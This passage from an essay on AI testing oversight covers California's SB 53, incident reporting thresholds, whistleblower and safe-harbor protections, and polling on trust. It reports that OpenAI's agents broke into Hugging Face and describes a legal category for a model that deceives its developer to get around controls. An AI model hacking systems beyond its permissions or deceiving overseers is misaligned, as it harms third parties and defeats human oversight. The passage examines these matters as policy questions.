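All these safeguards apply to what the testers already know. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives the state and the public some information that doesn't depend on a testing agreement. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report how far outside evaluators helped assess each new model, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal dangers that a test before public launch would miss.

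Publication has already let outsiders challenge a developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputed this reading. The Midas Project could make the accusation without access to the model because the law had forced OpenAI to publish the document it needed.

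Incident reporting has worked less well. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, a state official told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state would often have to investigate to know whether all these conditions were met, but it is supposed to use the report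 to decide whether to investigate.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An analysis for the California Legislature lists changes that narrowed some categories of incident to cases that cause harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure. Developers gained from each change, but the list doesn't show who asked for them.

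The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The groups agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, blaming a lack of safeguards for the hack. The lawsuit could bring out documents that OpenAI kept from the investigators.

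The state office must also publish yearly summaries of incidents, starting by January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The summaries will be anonymous, and because there are so few large developers, officials may have to leave out the details that would make a summary useful to avoid identifying a company.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These need new legislation, but Newsom has already signed a law that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The auditors could still lose clients for writing harsh reports.

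### Whistleblowers and uninvited testers

An employee may know that a developer gave the government a weak version of a model or left a bad result out of its files. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report a violation of the law to the authorities. Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents can also report a danger when no law has been broken, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

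The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators and contractors get no protection from retaliation. The people best placed to notice a misleading test may therefore be the least protected. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, although an employee can sue for damages. Legislators could extend protection from retaliation to anyone who tests a model under contract, and to government testers who report that their superiors have suppressed a finding.

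Independent researchers can also test public models without asking the developer, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the terms of service. In 2024 more than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor". Under the accompanying proposal, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Protection from bans matters because a ban can end a study faster than a lawsuit can.

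Outside researchers who test AI models have only narrow legal protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on problems such as bias. A statutory safe harbour would be more reliable. With that protection, a researcher who found a dangerous ability a week after launch could show that the official testers had missed it, though the statute would not give anyone access to an unreleased model.

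### Trust and trustworthiness

Polls suggest that Americans want testers who are independent of both companies and the government. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

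British people have similar worries. In an Ada Lovelace Institute poll of about 1,900 people, published in December 2025, 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI. All three polls predate the incidents of summer 2026. None included a question about a particular testing body, and few people could have named one.

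A testing body could be widely trusted without deserving it. Foreign aviation authorities relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX until the second crash, although the FAA had not understood how the aircraft's software worked. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, in people who are competent, honest and reliable, rather than more trust. A testing body could raise its poll ratings with a friendly website and reassuring reports without becoming more trustworthy. Publishing its mistakes would make it more trustworthy, though it might lower its ratings.

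### What openness costs

Every extra reader of a secret report adds some risk of a leak. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance each year of leaking it, through carelessness or a hack. With 20 readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%, and with 60 it is about 45%. A public auditor who reads a sample of files adds far less risk than giving several groups a tripartite seat.

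Consultation takes time too. If a public-interest group had five working days to comment on a test that lasts 20, the testers would lose a quarter of their time or the launch would slip by a week. Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation can slow policy in a fast-moving field. Publishing after the launch avoids the delay, but the public then learns of any problem too late to object.

Strict rules on jobs and shares will put off some good recruits, even if the government pays people while they wait. If the rules leave a testing body with nobody who has trained a large model, it will depend even more on what developers tell it.

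Developers may also share less. Arnold and Llerena note that most disclosure is voluntary and that companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI publicly described the Hugging Face hack, let outsiders investigate part of it, and now faces a lawsuit from California. A developer with a similar incident that nobody else has noticed may decide not to disclose it.

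A broader reporting duty would make it illegal for developers to stay silent, but a badly designed one can backfire. If a developer has to report only the risk assessments it chooses to carry out, it can avoid reporting bad news by doing fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set a minimum standard for the assessments. They would also let a company that is still dealing with an incident send a short notice first and a full account later.
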